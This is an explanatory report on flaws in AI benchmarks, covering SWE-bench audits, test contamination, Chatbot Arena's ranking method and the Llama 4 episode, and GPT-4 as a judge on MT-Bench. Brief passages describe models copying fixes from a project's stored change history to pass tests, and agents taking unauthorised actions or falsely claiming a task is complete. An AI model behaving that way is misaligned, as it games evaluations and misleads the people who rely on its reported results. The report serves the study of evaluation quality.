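A new test rules out memorised answers only until its problems leak into training data. Scale paid its workers about $180,000 for GSM1k, including the checks and the difficulty experiments, or roughly $150 for each problem in the final set. To test commercial models, the team had to send the problems to the companies that ran those models. The team thought the companies probably wouldn't train on the problems, but kept back a few unused ones in case the rest leaked.

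Privacy also makes a test harder to trust. Outsiders found MMLU's wrong answers because they could read the questions, which they can't do with a private test. *Benchmarking is Broken* warns that a test's creators could collude with a developer to favour its models. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit the secrecy by promising to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three open models of separate origin reached 95% on it.

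New problems of the same difficulty don't help with saturation either. GPT-4o already scored 92.9% on GSM1k in 2024, and *Math*, Scale AI's leaderboard built on GSM1k, has been labeled "deprecated" since January 2025. Test makers can keep adding questions that current models get wrong, but Hardt's group has proved that progress can stall after a few rounds of this, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

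## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two coding tests OpenAI stopped recommending

SWE-bench, the coding test on Karpathy's list, gives models real bugs to fix and grades the fixes by running the code. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released it in 2023, and a shorter version, SWE-bench Verified, became the usual measure of progress in AI coding. Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that its scores appear in model launches, sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI.

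### How the test works

The problems in SWE-bench come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each began when someone reported a bug or asked for a change, and a developer later submitted code to address it, along with tests. The model gets the original report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to edit the code to address the report. It does not get the developer's fix or the tests.

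The evaluator then runs two sets of tests on the edited code. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The second set passed before the fix and is run again to check that the model hasn't broken something else. The model earns the point only if every test in both sets passes.

Reusing a project's own tests saves a lot of work, but the developers wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". After some discussion, the developers decided to phase out the setting and warn anyone who used it. The test passes only if the warning matches the developers' wording exactly. A model given only the original report could hardly be expected to add a warning, let alone word it the same way.

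### From 1,699 problems to 500

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, an ability its safety policy treated as a possible source of risk. A test that made models look weaker than they were could therefore lead OpenAI to underestimate that risk. OpenAI worked with the creators of SWE-bench and 93 Python developers to find the unfair problems.

The developers checked 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another serious fault. The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems overall, which left about 539. It kept 500 of these, including as many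 of the longest tasks as it could, and released them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. The new set contained fewer long tasks, which explains some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar length, as expected if the developers had removed problems nobody could solve. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on text from the internet had probably seen the projects' code.

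### The February 2026 audit

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining problems were hard or flawed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports its audit of 138 problems that o3, one of its reasoning models, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

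They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required code details that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that nobody had asked for. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI reviewed, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and one reason a strong model fails is a test that rejects correct fixes. The figure amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. That is a minimum, since the engineers didn't review the other 362. o3 solved those consistently, so few of them can have tests that reject every reasonable fix, but some may have tests that accept bad ones. Even the minimum is well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI once estimated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label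 "Flawed".

A model that failed all 82 flawed problems could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was less than three points lower.

One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of how other programs are organised. A user complained that this program ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. If a type hint marked *a* as a string, the diagram should have shown that.

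Suppose a model resolves the user's complaint by editing the program so that it reads the hints and draws the right diagram. The developer who originally fixed the bug had put part of the work into a new function named `get_annotation`, and the tests begin by importing that function. The model's version doesn't have it, because the name wasn't in the bug report. Python stops with an import error before checking any diagrams, and the model gets no point.

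A problem from the mathematics library SymPy has the opposite fault. A developer had fixed three bugs together, but the task describes only one of them. The tests check all three, so a model that does exactly what the task asks will fail.

### Models that already knew the fix

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those problems were worth 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. One came from Django, a tool for building websites, and its tests required a setting that the problem description didn't call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

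A programmer who knew Django well might remember that too. To look for clearer evidence, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set. Each reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some problems. GPT-5 could see the fixes and could have given them away, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints.

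This is convincing evidence that all three companies' models had trained on some of the material. But OpenAI published only a handful of examples and no totals, so outsiders can't tell how many points each model gained or whether one company's models gained more than another's.

The narrow tests make contamination matter more. Remembering the fix helps a model on a fair problem, but on the pylint problem, remembering the name `get_annotation` is almost the only way to pass. As models solved nearly all the fair problems, more of the difference between their scores came from the unfair ones, where having seen the fix helps most. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro.

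### A harder test with the same weakness

Scale AI, which also paid for GSM1k, had built SWE-bench Pro to avoid these problems. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The fixes are long, averaging 107 lines of code across four files. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who builds on the code to share the result on the same terms. Scale hoped this would discourage companies from training on the code. Another 276 tasks use private code from startups, and Scale holds back the remaining 858.

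Scale also tried to deal with vague descriptions. It argued that removing every unclear task makes a test unrealistic, since real requests are often unclear, so its experts rewrote the descriptions instead. They also added a list of requirements and, for some tasks, specified the interface that the new code needed. This should have prevented failures like the one in pylint.

At launch, the best models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later, the top score was 80.3%. That rise overstates how much the models improved. According to Wombatech, a site that copies a vendor's comparison of scores, the 80.3% was Anthropic's own figure for Claude Fable 5, obtained with its own agent software (the program that lets a model open files and run commands). The highest score in Scale's own runs is 61.5%. GPT-5, which scored 23.3%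 at launch, now scores 41.8% in Scale's table. Scale had limited some of its runs to 50 steps with a cost cap, but most models in the table had 250 steps and no cap.

In July 2026 OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious ones. AI agents then examined each of these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken.

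The two audits are easier to compare when the flawed tasks appear as a share of both the tasks reviewed and the whole test:

| | SWE-bench Verified, engineers | SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher | SWE-bench Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the test | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Tasks found flawed | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% | 87.1% |
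| Share of the whole test | 16.4% | 27.4% | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken and withdrew its advice to use the test, five months after giving it. The estimate could be too high, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had already marked as suspicious, and OpenAI doesn't report mixing in ordinary ones to see how often the engineers would find fault with those. It could also be too low, because the filter may have missed some broken tasks.

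People can also disagree about what counts as broken. Scale reasonably argues that programmers cope with unclear requests all the time, but programmers can ask what the person meant, and a model taking this test can't. OpenAI tried to separate broken tasks from merely unclear ones by having its agents check whether a model could have worked out the missing detail from the nearby code. Some tasks are clearly broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

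### Why flawed tests push scores both ways

Most of the flaws lower scores by causing correct work to fail. Tests that check too little raise scores instead, because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%.

Datacurve tried to measure both kinds of error in SWE-bench Pro and in its own coding test, DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each, had ten model set-ups attempt each task three times, and asked a model judge whether each attempt solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE.

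With those rates, a model that truly solves a share *t* of the tasks would get a score of

0.76*t* + 0.085(1 − *t*)

A model that solves 80% of the tasks would score 62.5%, and one that solves 20% would score 22%, so a true gap of 60 points would shrink to about 40. A model that solved every task would score only 76%.

Anthropic's reported 80.3% is above that limit, but the limit was estimated from only 30 tasks and could easily be several points higher. The error rates may also differ between models. A model that has memorized the original code, or writes in the same style as the code's developers, will have fewer correct solutions rejected, so the errors could change the models' ranking as well as the gaps between their scores.

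Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the fix from the project's stored history of changes. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after the original report and cutting off network access.

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, which changed its ranking of coding agents. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code running Fable 5 came first with 77. The Decoder notes that Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests.

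### A competitor as auditor

OpenAI therefore had something to gain when it declared SWE-bench Pro broken. Its agent had done badly on the test in that ranking, and a rival had reported the top score. OpenAI also published the audit the same week it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

The findings may still be right. In February OpenAI had criticised a test it helped to create and used its own model as an example of contamination. Anyone can check the pylint case by reading the tests. Datacurve's results support the same conclusion, though Datacurve was promoting a competing test. The overall percentages are harder to trust than the examples because they depend on hundreds of judgements that outsiders can't see.

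Neither Scale AI nor the SWE-bench team appears to have replied publicly. In October 2026 Scale Labs still called the public tasks "contamination-resistant by design" and did not mention the audit. In June the SWE-bench website still offered the Verified set for "reliable evaluation", four months after OpenAI had stopped recommending it.

### The case for an audit trail

Jatin Ganhotra, who writes about coding agents, proposed the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in November 2026. Anyone who publishes a ranking would have to report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what checks they made for leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also give a separate score for any part of the test that is cleaner than the rest.

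Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its conclusions about both tests without saying which tasks had failed the audits. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI released all the developers' ratings for SWE-bench Verified.

Labels showing which tasks are flawed would let anyone recalculate a score with those tasks left out. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, so both have a published score of 80%. The first solves 30 of the 82 flawed problems and the second solves none. On the other 418, in which no one has found fault, the second model is clearly better, scoring 95.7% to the first's 88.5%.

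An audit trail would be expensive. Scale and OpenAI both had to pay experienced engineers to read code, which a small research group may not be able to afford. A public list of the tests' hidden requirements could also end up in training data, where it would help future models pass the flawed tasks. Publishing only which tasks are flawed would avoid most of that risk and still allow the second score.

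### What laboratories report now

Developers had doubts about these scores before the July audit. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it attached a note about memorisation to the model's SWE-bench Pro score. Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. By September, according to the coding-tool vendor Morph, there were no SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

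Some of the replacements are private. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no scores for rival models and did not say what the test contained. Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have also published results from their own tests. Outsiders can't check private tests for mistakes, and Ganhotra wants the same audit trail for them.

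Companies that build coding tests are also writing new tasks instead of collecting old ones. DeepSWE has 113, from 91 projects in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, each task was written from scratch and its solution was never submitted to the project, so there is no public fix to memorise. Handwritten tests grade each solution by what the program does, whatever its functions are called. With only 113 tasks, however, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better.

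Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades code on whether experienced open-source developers would accept it into their own projects. The developers set the criteria, which cover how well the code is designed as well as whether it works. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and the rest get a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The scores of the six models Cognition compares span 21.6 points, up from 7.6 on the previous version. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has its own stake in what counts as good code.

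## Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 entry

Chatbot Arena, which was also on Karpathy's list, ranks models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. Visitors to its website ask whatever they like, two models answer, and the visitors vote on the answers. New questions arrive every day, so developers can't simply memorise a published test, as they could with GSM8K. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched the site in 2023. By 2025 it was the "de facto standard" for comparing models, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena.

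### From a vote to a rating

A visitor asks a question and compares two answers, shown side by side without the models' names. The site calls each of these votes a battle.

A plain win rate would be a poor way to rank the models, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents wins more often. The Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a formula from 1952 that also underlies some sports rankings. It gives each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that

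P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The site reports them on a scale like the one for chess players, where a model's score *s* is 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant. In terms of scores, the formula becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*)/400))

For a 100-point lead, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so the stronger model's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 10-point lead gives it only a 51.4% chance.

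This is the same kind of curve as the Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to find bad exam questions, with an opponent in place of a question. It also allows comparisons between models that have never been paired directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This prediction is reliable only if the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, the questions stay similar over time, and enough shared opponents connect the models.

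### The Maverick that Meta entered

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open models. Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the Arena, as Mowshowitz recorded at the time. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

The public couldn't download that version. *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a copy of a report by The Verge, reports that researchers found an admission in Meta's fine print that it had "optimized" the Arena's version "for conversationality". The operators then published more than 2,000 of its battles. It consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released Maverick didn't write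 like that, and when the operators added it to the Arena, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Chatbot Arena's operators said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and that it should have made clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). Meta replied that it tried many versions and was curious to see what developers would do with the open one. The rules did not specifically forbid customised entries, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*).

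The votes were genuine, and people preferred the experimental version's answers. Much of the difference in rank probably came from style, since both versions were Maverick, but the phrase "optimized for conversationality" does not specify what else Meta had changed. Whatever the changes were, the score did not measure the model people could use.

### Why the best of 27 looks better than it is

The experimental Maverick was one of many models that Meta had tested on the Arena. Singh and colleagues analysed two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected battles from the site to look for models under false names. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the Arena's image-understanding ranking. Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025, and academic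 laboratories had none.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, so they have a stake in the outcome, though the team also included researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other institutions. The Cohere researchers began the study after noticing that one of the company's models appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will, on average, overstate the model's true score, even if the variants are identical. Suppose each variant gets 1,000 votes against equally good opponents, with no ties. The standard error of its win rate is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5/1,000, or about 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, one percentage point equals about seven points on the Arena's scale, so the standard error of the score is about 11 points. On average, the highest of 27 such scores is 2.0 standard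 errors above the true value, so luck alone adds about 22 points.

| Identical variants tested | Average gain with 1,000 votes each | Average gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

A 22-point lead raises the chance of winning a battle only from 50% to 53%, but it can move a model several places up the ranking. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them.

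In their published reply, Arena's operators correctly objected that the two scores' confidence intervals overlapped, and the 17-point gap was only about 1.1 standard errors. But this doesn't refute the researchers' point that a developer could publish whichever copy scored higher by chance and discard the other.

Developers usually test variants that differ, which can make the gain larger. Two versions of a bigger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated a family of differing variants and found that testing 20 of them added about 50 points to the best score. A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. The variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points to produce the first gain and about 65 to produce the second, so the two figures can't come from the same assumptions. The operators complained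 that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. The operators estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

The operators are right that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in. If luck adds 22 points to a score based on 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes reduce the excess to about seven points. But the gain from picking a variant that voters like better doesn't shrink. The operators consider this a benefit, because the Arena helps developers find their best models. That is fair if voters' preferences are a good measure of quality, but the Llama 4 episode is a reason to doubt that they are.

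### Who received the questions

Private tests also give a developer more of the visitors' questions. A company that runs its own model sees every question the Arena sends to it, while developers whose models run on someone else's servers could often request only 20% of the data from their battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the startup Reka.

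The operators replied that they deliberately showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. They also put open models' share of the battles at 40.9%, not 8.8%. Most of that disagreement is about what counts as open. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and separately counts models for which only the weights are public. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%.

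Access to the questions is valuable because some of them recur. In a sample of questions Cohere received, 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To measure how much the data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data. They tested these on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

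| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. This suggests that the model got better at Arena-style questions and answers without learning more of what MMLU tests. But no people voted in this experiment, as the operators pointed out, so it doesn't show how far the model would have risen on the Arena itself.

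Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the official list of retired models had only 47. A retired model keeps a score based on old questions, and the questions had changed. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early could be underrated. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the position of all four. The researchers had given the models very different strengths on the old and new questions, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking but doesn't measure how much it distorted the Arena's.

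### What the operators changed

The operators denied having a secret policy. They said that their rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. But they promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which the earlier rules had evidently left unclear. They also said they had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the Maverick entry.

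New rules from LMArena (2025) followed in May. They marked a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, until 2,000 fresh votes came in. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model that went through anonymous testing gets a "preliminary" label until it has enough new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules, which adopt some of the researchers' recommendations:

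| Recommendation from Singh and colleagues | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers receive the results privately and can withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No limit except the site's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
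| List every retired model | A public list exists |

Since July 2025 the operators have also given less weight to battles between models that are often paired. This corrects for unequal numbers of battles, but retired models still have no answers to new questions, and developers keep the data they have already received.

The Maverick entry would break the current rules, because the ranking includes only models that the public can use. Arena can list a model's score up to two weeks before release, but the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. The rules still allow a developer to tune the released model to please voters.

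Outsiders may also have less data to check. In its May 2025 rules, Chatbot Arena promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking, but its current rules mention only "a fraction of the data".

### What voters reward

Visitors often ask questions they can't answer themselves, so they can't always tell whether a reply is correct, but they can easily see whether it is long, neatly laid out and friendly. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on the Arena. Coverage of subjects is also uneven. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

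The Decoder reports that Karpathy had found Claude 3.5 to be among the best models for everyday use when it ranked much lower on the Arena, while some small models with little knowledge of the world ranked high.

The operators introduced an adjustment for style in August 2024. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the gap between two models in a particular battle becomes

gap = (*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*) + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

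Each *x* measures how the two answers differ in one respect, such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold phrases. Each *b* is the effect of that difference on voters' choices, in points. The program estimates these values together with the models' scores. It can do this because the same model writes long answers to some questions and short ones to others. The ranking uses only *s*, an estimate of how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

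Suppose model A wins 55% of its battles with model B, which corresponds to a 35-point lead. If A's answers are usually longer, and the votes show that the extra length adds 30 points, A's adjusted lead is only five points. With answers of equal length, A would be expected to win 50.7% of the battles.

When the operators first applied the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. These changes fit Karpathy's complaint. AlpacaEval, which uses a model as the judge, makes a similar correction for length.

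The adjustment can remove some real quality along with the padding, because a longer answer may be better if it contains more useful information. It also covers only features that a program can measure, such as the number of headings, and flattery is harder to measure. Style also affects votes differently depending on the task, so in August 2025 the operators stopped applying the adjustment by default to models that search the web.

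Human voters also have biases unrelated to the answers. In 2026 the Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, a position bias like those found in model judges. They also favoured models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. The operators added a term for each bias to the formula.

### A ranking with paying customers

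The Arena became a company in spring 2025 and raised $100 million in May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That September it began selling evaluations to businesses, including the laboratories whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. By then visitors had cast more than 82 million votes, according to Arena. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

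Because the company depends on developers' fees, it has less reason to limit the private testing that developers value, and its current rules still set no fixed limit. None of this shows that a customer can buy a higher rank.

The Arena also ranks agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) by signs other than votes, such as whether a user has to correct the model. In October 2026 it added an Alignment Index, which measures how often agents take unauthorised actions or falsely present a task as complete. Users may not notice these failures, so votes can't reliably measure them. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, model judges from several laboratories now review each sampled session in full, and the Arena counts a failure only when most of them agree.

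## MT-Bench, where GPT-4 was tested as a judge

LMSYS, the research group that launched Chatbot Arena, had already tried a cheaper way to compare chatbots. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the group used the model to grade other models' answers. That June it published a test of whether GPT-4's judgments matched people's, using a new set of questions called MT-Bench. GPT-4 agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, which helped make model judges standard practice.

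### GPT-4 grades a new chatbot

LMSYS first used GPT-4 as a judge to promote Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot it had made for about $300 by training Meta's LLaMA on 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. For the announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), GPT-4 helped to write 80 questions, then read pairs of answers to them and gave each answer a score out of 10. Vicuna totalled 638 points and ChatGPT 693, so LMSYS advertised Vicuna as having 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In a footnote, LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and it also admitted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code or mathematics.

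Vicuna's score of 638 beside ChatGPT also depended on the opponent. When GPT-4 graded Vicuna's answers beside those of Alpaca, a weaker chatbot from Stanford, it gave them 704 points, 66 more. The claim of "90% of ChatGPT's quality" therefore describes one pairing, not a fixed level of ability.

Two months later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, reported a worse problem. They gave LMSYS's questions and prompt to two judges, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and ran every comparison twice with the answers in opposite orders. The prompt already told the judge not to let the order affect its verdict. These are the results for Vicuna against ChatGPT:

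| Judge | Vicuna's win rate when shown first | Vicuna's win rate when shown second | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |

With ChatGPT as the judge, swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict on most questions, and Vicuna could win or lose heavily depending on whether its answers came first or second. GPT-4's verdict changed on slightly less than half of the questions, and some of those changes were to or from a tie. When Vicuna's opponent was Alpaca, only four of GPT-4's 80 verdicts changed. The order mattered most when the two answers were close in quality.

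### Eighty questions and 58 experts

LMSYS researchers then tested how far people could trust such a judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued that exams like MMLU largely failed to measure what makes a chatbot useful. Training LLaMA-7B on 3,000 well-chosen conversations raised its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3, but raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10.

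MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up, which tests whether the model can keep track of a conversation. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

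Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 (the model then behind ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. They form 15 pairs, so 80 questions with two turns each give 2,400 comparisons. The model judges graded all of them. Fifty-eight people graded at least 20 questions each, were paid $20 per 20 questions, and cast about 3,000 votes. Most were graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues considered more skilled than ordinary crowd workers and called experts, though they were not specialists in the subject of every question.

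### Three ways to ask for a grade

For pairwise comparison, the prompt labels the two answers A and B. The model is told to act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions. It is told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The judge writes a short comparison, then a code letter for A, B or a tie, which a script can read.

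The MT-Bench prompt asks for the comparison before the scores, the reverse of the order in the Vicuna prompt. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after a score can't influence that score. When Wang and colleagues put the explanation before the scores, GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three human graders rose from 52.7% to 56.5%.

In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time from 1 to 10. With many models, this takes far fewer judgments than comparing answers in pairs. Thirty models make 435 pairs, which would take 69,600 comparisons on MT-Bench's 160 turns, or twice that if the judge compares each pair in both orders. Scoring each answer alone takes 4,800 grades. However, a judge may give two slightly different answers the same score, and scores may shift when the evaluator changes the judge.

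The third method adds a reference answer to either kind of prompt and tells the judge to compare each assistant's answer with it. This method suits mathematics and other questions with a definite solution.

When Zheng and colleagues put a question and its follow-up in separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes confused the two assistants' earlier answers. In one case, the user had asked for five ideas based on famous artworks and then for a plan for the second idea. Assistant A planned its own second idea, about a Dalí painting, but GPT-4 marked it down because Assistant B's second idea had been about the *Mona Lisa*. Showing both complete conversations in one prompt greatly reduced such mistakes.

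### How often GPT-4 and the experts agreed

Zheng and colleagues measured agreement as the chance that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen expert gave the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time on the first turn, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. On the second turn, the figures were 85% and 82%. GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as often in single-answer grading, once the researchers converted its scores into wins and losses.

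GPT-4 could agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge. Suppose three experts vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three experts. On the first turn, a judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with individual experts 90% of the time, the highest rate possible. GPT-4's 85% is about halfway between that and the 81% of the time that experts agreed with each other.

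The average also depends on how closely matched the models are. GPT-4 and the experts agreed about 70% of the time on pairs of models that were close in quality, and nearly always on the most unequal pairs. MT-Bench's six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which often failed to answer the question at all, to GPT-4 itself. Six evenly matched models would probably have given a lower average.

When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things the experts missed, or its explanations may have persuaded them just by being fluent. To tell which, the researchers would have had to show the experts some wrong explanations.

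### Swapping the answers

Zheng and colleagues tested the judges for position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. They had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, which gave 80 pairs of similar answers, and each judge compared every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs. It favoured whichever answer came first for 30% and whichever came second for 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent for 46.2% of pairs and Claude-v1 for 23.8%.

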